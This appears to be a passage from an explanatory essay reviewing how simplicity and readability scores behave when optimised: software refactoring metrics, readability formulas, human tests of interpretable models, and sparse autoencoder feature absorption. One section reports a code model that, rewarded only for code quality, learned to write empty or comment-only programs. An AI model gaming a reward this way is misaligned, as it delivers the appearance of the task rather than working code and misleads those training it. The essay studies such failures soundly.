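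Other searches looked for edits that would widen or narrow the numerical gap between two metrics, and found 25,682 that widened a gap and 19,739 that narrowed one. In five cases the search closed the gap completely, for example between LSCC and a metric called Class Cohesion on the drawing program JHotDraw. On JRDF, a library for handling data, it closed only 0.008% of the gap between the same two metrics. Most of the available edits rearrange inheritance, through which a class takes fields and methods from a parent class. In JHotDraw 86% of classes inherit this way, compared with 6% in JRDF, which probably explains much of the difference. How far a search can change a score evidently depends on the available edits as well as on the score's definition.

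Ó Cinnéide and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a cohesion metric counts inherited fields and methods, which earlier researchers had treated as a minor choice. When a search on JHotDraw improved the ordinary version of LSCC, the version that counts inheritance tended to get worse, with a correlation of −0.87 between the two. This happened mainly because moving a little-used field from a class up to its parent can improve the ordinary score. The move makes the class look more cohesive and the parent less so, and the program's average improves if the class carries more weight than the parent. But the class can still use the field, so its cohesion hasn't really changed, and the inheritance version reflects only the harm to the parent.

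These experiments involved no readers, and Ó Cinnéide and colleagues don't claim that the refactored programs were better designed than the originals. When two metrics conflict, they can't both be measuring the same property, but we can't tell from the conflict which, if either, corresponds to what a reader needs.

### What engineers thought of the designs

Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, began with a simple design that eroded over years of maintenance. In *Learning from optimization*, Barros, Farzat and Travassos (2015) used a search to regroup its classes into modules, hoping to recover something like the original design. The search optimized for two properties that textbooks recommend, high cohesion within modules and low coupling (few connections) between them. It improved those scores, but the resulting designs were complex and "would hardly be acceptable to developers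 maintaining Ant". Simons, Singer and White (2015), in *Search-based Refactoring*, describe this as a case where an expert saw no improvement.

This evidence comes from one system and one expert, but it is one of the few cases in which someone optimised a software score hard and then asked whether a person would want the result. Barros and colleagues also conclude that optimisation is useful for testing theories of good design, because it creates extreme designs that researchers would seldom find in real projects.

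Simons and colleagues studied why engineers' judgments of software designs might differ from metrics. Five experienced engineers drew ten class diagrams, which show a program's classes and the connections between them, for a cash machine and a cruise booking system. The researchers then surveyed professional engineers, who each rated how understandable, flexible and reusable one design was, and received 49 usable responses. They compared the ratings with five metrics, including the number of classes, the number of methods and the coupling between classes. The correlations with understandability ranged from −0.27 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

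These results are weaker evidence against the metrics than they may seem. With 49 responses, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest one. Coupling came closest, at −0.27, in the direction textbooks predict. The correlations were also with individual ratings, not averages over many readers.

When engineers explained their understandability ratings, 22 wanted information that a class diagram doesn't contain, such as how the program behaves when it runs or what its users need. Ten mentioned how clearly the design reflected the real-world problem. No metric computed from the diagram could measure these things. Simons and colleagues conclude that automated refactoring needs a person in the loop.

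Simons and colleagues did not optimise any designs, however. People drew all ten, so the survey belongs with the studies of ordinary code. The researchers considered generating the designs with refactoring tools, but no available tool met their requirements. With a suitable tool, they could have combined the optimisation that Ó Cinnéide and colleagues carried out with the human judgements that those experiments lacked.

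### When developers obey a warning

Ordinary programmers face much weaker pressure to optimise a score. SonarSource's tool flags functions with high Cognitive Complexity, and developers decide how to respond. When the company introduced the score, it examined 22 open-source projects and counted a team as accepting the score if it fixed the flagged code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that the acceptance rate was 77% and that SonarSource argued developers' response was the most important measure of success.

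A high fix rate is some evidence that the warnings aren't absurd, because developers tend to ignore tools that waste their time. But a fix only has to lower the function's score, which may not make the code easier to understand. For example, a function that scores 16 is one point over the default limit, and a developer can clear the warning by moving one nested condition into its own function, whether or not the next reader finds the code easier. Developers may also comply because a warning is a nuisance, or because their team won't accept code that triggers one. Muñoz Barón and colleagues didn't consider the fix rate sufficient validation, but the experiments they pooled didn't test such fixes either. To find out whether the fixes helped, someone would have to give the original and rewritten functions to people who had seen neither.

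### A learned score, tested on readers

*Modeling Readability to Improve Unit Tests* (Daka, Campos and colleagues, 2015) did make such a comparison. A unit test is a short program that checks whether a small part of a larger program works. Tools can generate unit tests automatically, but the results are often ugly, with long chains of unnecessary objects. Daka and colleagues wanted the tool EvoSuite to produce readable tests.

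Daka and colleagues fitted a formula to people's ratings instead of choosing a simplicity score in advance. They collected 15,669 ratings of 450 tests from online workers who had passed a short Java quiz. To predict the average rating, they used a search to choose among 116 features of the code, such as the length of the longest line and the number of different identifiers. The best formula from 1,000 runs of this search had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings. But when people had to say which of two tests was more readable, its correlation with their choices was only 0.49. The search had partly fitted the noise in the ratings, as regressional Goodhart would predict. Daka and colleagues then ran the search again, judging each formula by both kinds of data. The best formula this time used 24 features and had correlations of 0.79 with the ratings and 0.73 with the choices.

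To make a test more readable, EvoSuite replaces statements in the test with alternatives, discards any version that no longer exercises the same part of the program, and keeps the one with the highest predicted readability. This optimisation pressure is mild, because only 56% of tests had any alternative, and those had about five on average. The average score rose by just 1.9%.

Daka and colleagues showed online workers pairs of tests and asked which test in each pair was more readable. The workers picked the optimised one 69% of the time. The researchers used three pairs for each of 30 classes, choosing those with the largest differences in score.

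The researchers then tested comprehension. Thirty students looked at tests for ten classes and decided whether each test would pass or fail. Some saw the original version of a test and others the optimised one. The table shows five of the ten pairs, with the original figure first:

| Class under test | Predicted readability | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CharRange` | 3.82 → 4.04 | 4.35 → 1.93 | 50% → 100% |
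| `FilterListIterator` | 3.10 → 3.73 | 4.75 → 3.00 | 71% → 86% |
| `FixedOrderComparator` | 2.63 → 3.30 | 4.92 → 3.31 | 64% → 23% |
| `Option` | 3.55 → 4.01 | 2.21 → 2.69 | 100% → 75% |
| `PluginRules` | 2.49 → 3.46 | 6.43 → 6.04 | 73% → 63% |
| Average of all ten | 3.14 → 3.75 | 4.66 → 4.00 | 68% → 66% |

On average, students answered 14% faster and about as accurately. This is a modest success for a score used as a target, though the differences were statistically significant for only two of the ten pairs. Across the pairs, the correlation between the gain in predicted readability and the time saved was almost exactly zero. The largest time saving came from `CharRange`, where the score rose least.

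`Option` shows one way the score went wrong. The formula gives extra points to a test that expects an exception, the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. Such tests tend to be short and tidy. The optimised test for `Option` expected an exception, and students were slower and less accurate on it than on the original. Daka and colleagues suggest that exceptional behaviour is harder to follow than normal behaviour, even when the code looks cleaner. They had trained the formula on people's ratings of the tests' readability, so it rewarded tests that looked readable. They propose training a future version on the answers to comprehension questions.

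### The same experiment in prose

Writers faced a similar problem with manuals and consumer contracts. By the early 1980s the US Navy had an estimated 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) explains that testing so much text on readers wasn't feasible and that expert judges disagreed. Military specifications therefore increasingly set a limit on scores from a readability formula, which uses features of the words and sentences to estimate the school grade a reader needs. Of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents, two-thirds did the same.

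The formulas predicted comprehension well for texts that already existed. Duffy and U'Ren tested what happened when someone rewrote a text to improve its score. They took eight passages from a standard reading test, with an average reading grade of 11.3, and made three versions of each. Simpler words lowered the average grade to 9.6, simpler sentences lowered it to 7.7, and both together lowered it to 5.5.

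Navy recruits read the passages in five experiments that varied the time allowed and the type of test. In some conditions, recruits didn't see the questions until the text was gone. With one exception, the rewriting had no practical effect on comprehension. Weaker readers did better when they had to learn from the text before seeing the questions, but only with the version that simplified just the words, which was also the version that had improved the score least.

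Defenders of the formulas already had answers to this kind of result. The readability researcher George Klare warned against mechanically swapping in shorter words to improve a score, and recommended familiar words and direct sentences instead. Duffy and U'Ren followed guidelines of that kind. Klare also argued that easier text might not help people who were highly motivated, knew the subject or had plenty of time, so Duffy and U'Ren chose topics the recruits didn't know and readers with little motivation. This made the test fair to the formula, at least for passages that were mostly about 200 words long.

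The formula is a good predictor but a poor target, which is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that conscientious writers use simple words and short sentences but also organise their material well and give examples. The formula measures only the words and sentences, and changing those doesn't improve the organisation or add examples.

Shortening sentences can even remove information a reader needs. "The pump failed because the valve was closed" has eight words. "The pump failed. The valve was closed." averages three and a half words per sentence, but the reader now has to guess how the two facts are connected. Splitting the delivery-fee function has much the same effect, because each part gets simpler but the reader has to do more work to put the parts together.

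### Rewarding models that write code

Software scores are now also used directly as training objectives. Developers train code-writing language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward programs more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the code works, but researchers have begun adding scores from linters, tools that check code for suspicious or untidy patterns. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) includes a reward from the linter pylint, which covers style and complexity, in experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses the linter Ruff for one part of a reward that also covers grammar and task requirements.

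*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) describes early experiments, on a data set about security flaws, in which the reward measured only code quality. The model learned to write empty programs or programs containing only comments. A reward for low complexity would have the same loophole, because an empty function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0, the lowest possible values.

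The researchers fixed the problem by also rewarding code that works. Suppose an empty program gets 1 for quality, a working solution gets 0.6, and working code earns an extra reward of *w*. The working solution then scores higher if *w* is more than 0.4. But this only prevents tricks that break the program. The five-function version of the delivery fee code passes every test that the one-function version passes, so rewarding low scores per function would still encourage a model to write it.

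Some researchers use another language model to judge readability. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of methods for improving AI-written code, warns that code length can distort such judgements, and it found no study of code that controls for this. Rewards based only on analysis tools instead push models towards short or empty code.

The most encouraging result comes from *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025). Its reward combined correctness with an automated score for maintainability, security, reliability and performance. The trained models' code scored higher on quality and was no less correct than the baseline models' code. Expert annotators who didn't know which model had written what confirmed the improvement. So training on a computed score can produce code that experts also judge to be better.

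But those experts judged general quality, not how well they understood the code, and the two can differ, as they did for Daka and colleagues' optimised tests. Researchers seldom look for such side effects. *Beyond Passing Tests* found that only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality they hadn't set out to improve. It found no well-documented study that trained a code-writing model on a learned readability reward and then measured readability or maintainability independently.

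## Do people understand smaller models better?

Interpretability researchers have run their own reading experiments, mostly between 2010 and 2021, on models small enough to read in full. These were decision trees, sets of if-then rules, or linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed coefficient and add up the results. To make such a model legible, people usually penalise its size, with a penalty for each question in a tree, rule in a set or input to a linear model.

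A reader can simulate a model, which means working out what it will predict for a new input. They can also trust it, by accepting its predictions or finding its rules convincing, or catch its errors, by noticing when a prediction or a rule is wrong. A bank that asks an auditor to read its credit model mostly wants the auditor to find errors, and a model that is easy to simulate may not make its errors much easier to find.

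### Simulating a model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model that used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so only the presentation of the model differed.

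Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the coefficients of the two-input model came closest, while those who saw all eight coefficients did even worse than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. So a smaller model was much easier to simulate, provided people could see how it worked.

Older studies mostly found that people understand smaller models better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) cites a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently as models grew. It also cites a 2016 study by Piltaver and colleagues that found a clear relationship between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them.

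But size can mean several things, and readers don't find them equally costly. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rules by hand about which foods or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over an answer. Participants simulated the rules, checked a suggested answer, or judged whether changing one fact would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The table shows how much each change to the rules added to the time people took to answer correctly:

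| Change to the rules | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant, and the effects of length were significant in only one of the two settings. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably slowed down when the rules got harder, as readers of code seem to do.

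A concept here is a combination of conditions that several rules share. Adding one concept slowed readers as much as adding five or six lines, so penalising the number of lines would prioritise the wrong thing. Designers of rule-learning systems have also worked to reduce overlap between rules. This is close to penalising repetition, which mattered least of the changes.

More surprisingly, readers were faster when each rule spelled out a combination in full than when a separate line named the combination for other rules to use. Splitting the delivery-fee function into five has the same drawback. The experiment put names at a disadvantage, because they were new to the reader and every question required every concept. Familiar names might well save time, but someone reading a neural network also meets mostly unfamiliar concepts.

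### A sparse last layer

An image classifier's last layer is a linear model, whose inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. In a common network called ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of them, and the last layer normally gives every one some weight for every class of object. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and retrained only this layer, with a penalty on its weights $\beta$:

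$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_1\right]$$

The L1 term sets most weights to zero, and the squared term penalizes large ones. With 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

They then tested online workers on 1,000 tasks. In each task, a worker saw pictures representing five features that the model uses to recognise a class, along with the features' weights but not the class name. The worker then guessed which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. Workers were correct 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% expected by chance.

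The number of features shown explains part of this gap. The five shown are about a fifth of the features the sparse layer uses for a class, but a tiny part of those the dense layer uses. When Wong and colleagues restricted each layer to its ten largest weights per class, the sparse layer's accuracy fell only to 70%, while the dense layer's fell to 58%. Someone with time for only a few features therefore learns much more about the sparse model. In a separate task, workers could identify what activated a feature in 20% more cases for the sparse model, which is some evidence that the penalty also selected clearer features.

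Unlike most of the evidence so far, this result comes from people reading a model trained on a simplicity score. The score did well, but the test was an easy one. The penalty could only select among features that ordinary training had already produced, so it couldn't lower the score by changing what a feature meant. The workers also saw only one penalty strength, so we don't know whether a stronger penalty would have helped more or made things worse.

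### Trusting a model

After seeing each prediction, participants in the apartment experiments estimated the price themselves. They followed the two-input model with visible coefficients no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden ones. The first experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. Participants in that experiment reported slightly more confidence in the simpler model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

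For their third experiment, with 1,000 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a standard measure called weight of advice. If someone first estimates $u_1$, then sees the model's prediction $m$ and changes the estimate to $u_2$, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

A person who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight people gave to the two models again did not differ significantly. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

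Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They generated 158 pairs of rules from data, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases, and collected 1,002 judgments of which rule in a pair was more plausible. In one pair about edible mushrooms, one rule had four conditions, including broad gills and a brown spore print, and the other used only smell. The table gives the Kendall correlation between length and plausibility, which is positive when people found longer rules more plausible.

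| Topic | First group | Group tested on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 0.05 | not tested |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | not tested |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any topic. Some of the preference for longer ones may come from misreading "and". "Friends and colleagues" can mean everyone in either group, so a reader might think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases, when it makes it cover fewer. Among people who had passed a test on this, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

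Experts can also find a model too small. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred a display that gave a weight to every attribute. In a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students found larger models more comprehensible on a topic they were likely to know about, but preferred smaller ones on an unfamiliar topic.

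People's failure to trust small models more isn't necessarily a problem, since trust helps only when it is warranted, and people judge that imperfectly. When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, they favoured rules with higher accuracy but ignored the number of films. In one pair, one rule was right for 53% of the 55 films it covered and the other for 52% of 995, so the slightly higher figure rested on far less evidence. Because of this, training a model to seem plausible could produce long rules that fit only a handful of cases.

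### Catching errors

The apartment experiments also tested whether people would correct a mistake by the model. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of how many bathrooms make sense, so it values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The number of inputs seemed to make little difference.

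Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the coefficients might have distracted people from the odd apartment, or that people who simulated the model well might have stuck too closely to the inflated price they had just written down. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the coefficients did no worse than the others. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the simulation step, and those who saw the coefficients did worse again. This difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That fits the distraction explanation better, because people needed only a reminder to look at the apartment.

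But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the misleading test cases by reading the model's coefficients to see where it would go wrong. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor's job is closer to theirs than to the participants', because an auditor can study the model itself and look for inputs that would make it fail, while the participants only checked one prediction after another. The experiments didn't test whether a smaller model makes it easier to find such inputs.

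In an example from Wong and colleagues, sparsity probably helped people understand a model. They studied a model that rates how toxic online comments are. An earlier version had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to remove the bias. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse last layer and looked at which words activated the features it used. Identity words made up 43% of the words for features that counted as evidence *against* toxicity. They then added the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly called toxic. This changed 74% of the verdicts to non-toxic with the sparse layer and 62% with the original dense layer, so the fault revealed by the sparse layer was also in the original model. However, experts did the inspection, and no comparison group tried to find the fault by reading the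 dense layer.

They also tested whether people can explain a known error. For more than 30% of the sparse image model's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. When workers saw a picture of the feature that most favoured the wrong answer, without the class names, they said it matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for random features.

### Penalising the size of an imitation

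Counting weights says little about how many steps a person needs to simulate a model. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, tried to penalise those steps directly. They ran the network on a set of examples, trained a decision tree to copy its yes-or-no predictions, and counted how many questions the tree asks on average before it reaches an answer. This average, $\Omega(W)$, depends on the network's weights $W$, and they added it to the usual prediction loss:

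$$\min_W\ \sum_n \text{loss}\big(y_n,\hat y_n(W)\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(W)$$

Training a tree gives no derivatives, so they couldn't minimise $\Omega$ directly. Instead they trained a second, small network to estimate $\Omega$ from the main network's weights, and used the derivatives of the estimate. The small network learned from weights that had come up during the main network's training and from random ones. It needed regular retraining because the main network's weights kept moving away from those examples.

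They tested the method on several tasks, including records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. When the imitating tree took 2 to 10 questions on average to reach a prediction, networks trained with the method on the sepsis data scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with L1 or squared penalties on the weights, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Penalizing weights is evidently a poor way to get a network that a short tree can imitate.

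*Beyond Sparsity* describes the resulting models as easier for people to simulate, but its evidence is the number of questions a tree asks, not readers' times or answers. Counting questions is much closer to what a reader does than counting weights, but it can still mislead. Suppose a tree asks 95 of every 100 patients two questions and the other five patients twenty. It averages 2.9 questions, so it scores better than a tree that asks everyone three. Yet an auditor may care most about the unusual patients. Wu and colleagues accepted this because counting every node would penalise accurate trees that need complicated logic for only a few cases.

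The tree also only imitates the network. Across all the tasks, the two agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples. A specialist in sepsis found one tree sensible because it predicted the need for a ventilator from measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital looked odd, since it gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of dying. That could be a real error in the network, but agreement was lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the error may be in the tree instead. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) later used a separate tree for each of several predefined regions of the data, for cases where one tree imitates the whole network badly.

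### Putting people in the search

The other way to get closer to readers is to time them, as Lage and colleagues did in their 2018 search. They looked for the model $M$ with the highest value of

$$p(X\mid M)\,p(M)$$

The first factor is high if the model predicts the data $X$ accurately enough. The second is larger the faster people can work out the model's predictions. It is the only part that requires people, so the search tries to measure it as seldom as possible:

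1. Train hundreds of models (500 decision trees, or 250 neural networks) with varied settings, and keep those that pass an accuracy threshold.
2. Time people on one model.
3. Use the times so far to predict the average time $\mu$ for every untested model, along with the uncertainty $\sigma$ of each prediction. Models that rely on similar inputs get similar predictions.
4. Test the model with the lowest $\mu-\sigma$ next, and return to step 3.

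Subtracting the uncertainty from the predicted time makes the search explore models it is less sure about. If one model is expected to take 20 seconds, give or take 2, and another 23 seconds, give or take 7, the search tests the second because it might take only 16. For a neural network, people read a small tree that imitates the network near one particular input.

Lage and colleagues ran the search with machine-learning researchers as readers. Seven worked with models that predict income from census data, and nine with models that identify poisonous mushrooms. Each person answered eight questions in each of ten rounds, which gave about 560 timed answers for the census and 720 for the mushrooms. Response times fell in both runs. For mushrooms, the search ended with the tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while for the census it ended with the tree that used the fewest inputs.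 The search had no access to these scores, so people's response times led it to a different kind of simplicity in each run.

With so few readers, the differences in time were not statistically significant, and both outcomes could be partly chance. Recruiting more people would not have easily solved this. In a pilot with online workers, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds on one model and 24 others averaged 30.9 seconds on another, but times varied too much to tell the models apart. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search with groups of that size would cost about $1,000. An AI company could easily afford that, but the search would test only about ten models. They reduced the variation by using the same readers throughout, and they recommend running such studies with the people who will actually use the models.

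### From whole models to fragments

Recent experiments add little about the effect of size. *ReShap* (2026) had 50 people predict the moves of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, and recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. But everyone read the same tree, so the experiment can't show whether a smaller one would have been easier. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared solutions to combinatorial problems, not trained models. They chose about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference between two solutions on a complexity measure related to familiar rules of thumb. Similar experiments on features and circuits seem to be rare, and the recent tests of sparse models and of Goodfire's neuron descriptions used language models as readers instead of people.

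Results on small models should partly carry over to fragments of large ones. A reader of a circuit also has limited time and attention, so a circuit with fewer parts should be easier to simulate. The effort of learning new concepts may matter even more. Everyone knows what a bathroom is, but someone reading a circuit has to learn what each feature means before following how the features connect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that descriptions of features treat activations in isolation, whereas many behaviours come from parts interacting across layers.

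A fragment also leaves things out. Someone who reads all of a two-input price model can calculate its predictions exactly, but someone who reads a circuit perfectly may still be wrong about the network. Suppose the output is yes or no, the reader simulates the fragment correctly with probability $a$, and the fragment agrees with the full model with probability $f$. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the reader predicts the full model correctly with probability

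$$af+(1-a)(1-f)$$

If readers predict a tiny fragment with accuracy $a=0.98$ and the fragment matches the full system with frequency $f=0.75$, they predict the full system correctly 74% of the time. With a larger fragment that is harder to read but more faithful, with $a=0.90$ and $f=0.95$, they are correct 86% of the time. Experiments on whole small models measure only $a$. A size penalty on fragments could raise $a$ while making readers worse at predicting the full system.

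There also isn't always a single fragment to read. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), changing the examples used to find a circuit can produce a substantially different one, even when the new examples represent the same concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most detailed circuit analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. An experiment on fragments therefore has to compare readers' predictions with the full model's output, on inputs that weren't used to find the fragment. Wong and colleagues came close to this by scoring workers against the whole network's output on images from a validation set.

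## What sparsity penalties do to learned features

An SAE, unlike the sparse last layer that Wong and colleagues trained, learns its dictionary under the sparsity penalty. Training can therefore lower the penalty by changing what the latents represent, and some of these changes produce latents that look easy to interpret but are misleading.

### A cheaper dictionary with a misleading latent

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains feature absorption with an example in which a network represents two features as perpendicular directions of length one. The general feature *p* means "starts with S" and the specific feature *c* means "the word *short*", so *c* never occurs without *p*. An SAE could learn one latent for *p* and one for *c*, or it could learn *p* and a merged latent, (*p* + *c*)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at one.

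| Input | L0 with *p* and *c* | L0 with *p* and merged | L1 with *p* and *c* | L1 with *p* and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *p* + *c* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and the second dictionary has the lower penalty under both L0 and L1. But its latent for *p* does not activate on "short", so someone who sees it activate on "sand", "silver" and "soup" will wrongly conclude that it detects every word starting with S.

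In the earlier example of two features that could each occur alone, merging them lowered L1 only if they appeared together on more than about 41% of inputs. Here merging lowers L1 however rare *c* is, because the merged latent never raises the L1 penalty on any input. This would no longer hold if *c* sometimes occurred alone, because reconstructing *c* from the second dictionary takes a negative amount of *p*, which the ReLU rules out.

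Training can reach the merged latent in small steps. Let δ be the amount of *p* that the specific latent has taken over, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On the input *p* + *c*, the general latent then has strength 1 − δ. If the specific latent's direction keeps length one, its strength is √(1 + δ²), and the total is

$$L_1=1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The L1 penalty falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as absorption increases. (Chanin and colleagues let the direction grow longer in their proof, so their L1 falls from 2 to 1.) L0, however, stays at 2 until the general latent switches off completely.

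They also trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the merged latent for that pair and still recovered the other two. A top-k SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed features, since using one latent instead of two lets it use another latent within its limit. In another test, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent then still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

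### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letter of a word, a feature whose correct value they could check. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that detects that letter directly from the model's activations.

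One SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that activates on most words starting with S. It does not activate on "short", but another latent, which most readers would simply label "short", activates on variants of that word. The "short" latent points only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Switching it off had no significant effect if its S component had already been removed, so the model had been getting the letter from that component.

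Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption if the probe identified the letter, no latent for that letter activated, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs that were sparser or had larger dictionaries. They consider their count conservative because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several latents or where the main latent activates weakly.

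An absorbed latent is a particular problem for an auditor who wants to confirm that something is absent. A latent that appears to detect deceptive text may fail to activate on one kind of deception because a more specific latent activates instead, so its inactivity doesn't show that the text is free of deception. The auditor would have to know about the exception to look for it.

Sparsity also affected the kind of mistake the letter latents made. In very sparse SAEs, the latents that activated usually did so on the right words but missed many others, while those in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but activated on more wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes.

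### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries often divide a general feature among several latents. Researchers call this feature splitting. A latent for mathematics in a small SAE might become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L".

They detected splits by training a classifier on the single best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. For L, adding the second latent raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.08, indicating that L had split. For N, adding latents made almost no difference, so N had not split. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, probably because representing a capital L takes two active latents if letter and case have separate latents, but only one if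 there is a latent for capital L.

Splitting is less harmful than absorption because a reader can find both latents and combine them, whereas absorption leaves no sign that anything is missing. Chanin and colleagues point out that a separate latent for capital L is sometimes more useful than a general one. The main drawback of splitting is the extra time it takes to find and describe more latents.

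### Too few active latents, and too many

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct value for L0, and that an SAE with too low an L0 learns the wrong features even if those features don't form a hierarchy. Researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values giving a simpler description and a larger reconstruction error.

In an experiment on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

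A simplified case shows where the mixing comes from. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent on inputs that contain feature *a*, so it has to leave out feature *b*, whose strength is always 0 or 1. Suppose also that the fixed offset an SAE adds to every reconstruction supplies *b*'s average strength, 0.3. If *b* is present on 60% of the inputs that contain *a*, their reconstructions average 0.3 too little of *b*. Adding 0.3 of *b* to the latent for *a* corrects the average and cuts the squared error in *b*'s direction from 0.33 to 0.24. If *b* never occurs with *a*, the offset supplies 0.3 too much, and the best latent for *a* contains −0.3 of *b*.

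Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the negative components especially troublesome because many concepts in language rarely occur together. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative Harry Potter component.

Better optimisation wouldn't help, because at an L0 of 5 the trained SAE had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true dictionary (4.88). Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and by that standard they would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, an SAE that started with the correct dictionary moved away from it when they set L0 to 1.8.

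Too much sparsity early in training can also cause damage that remains after the sparsity is corrected. The SAE learned the true features when its L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to the correct value of 11, but when its L0 started at 2 and was raised to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end of training.

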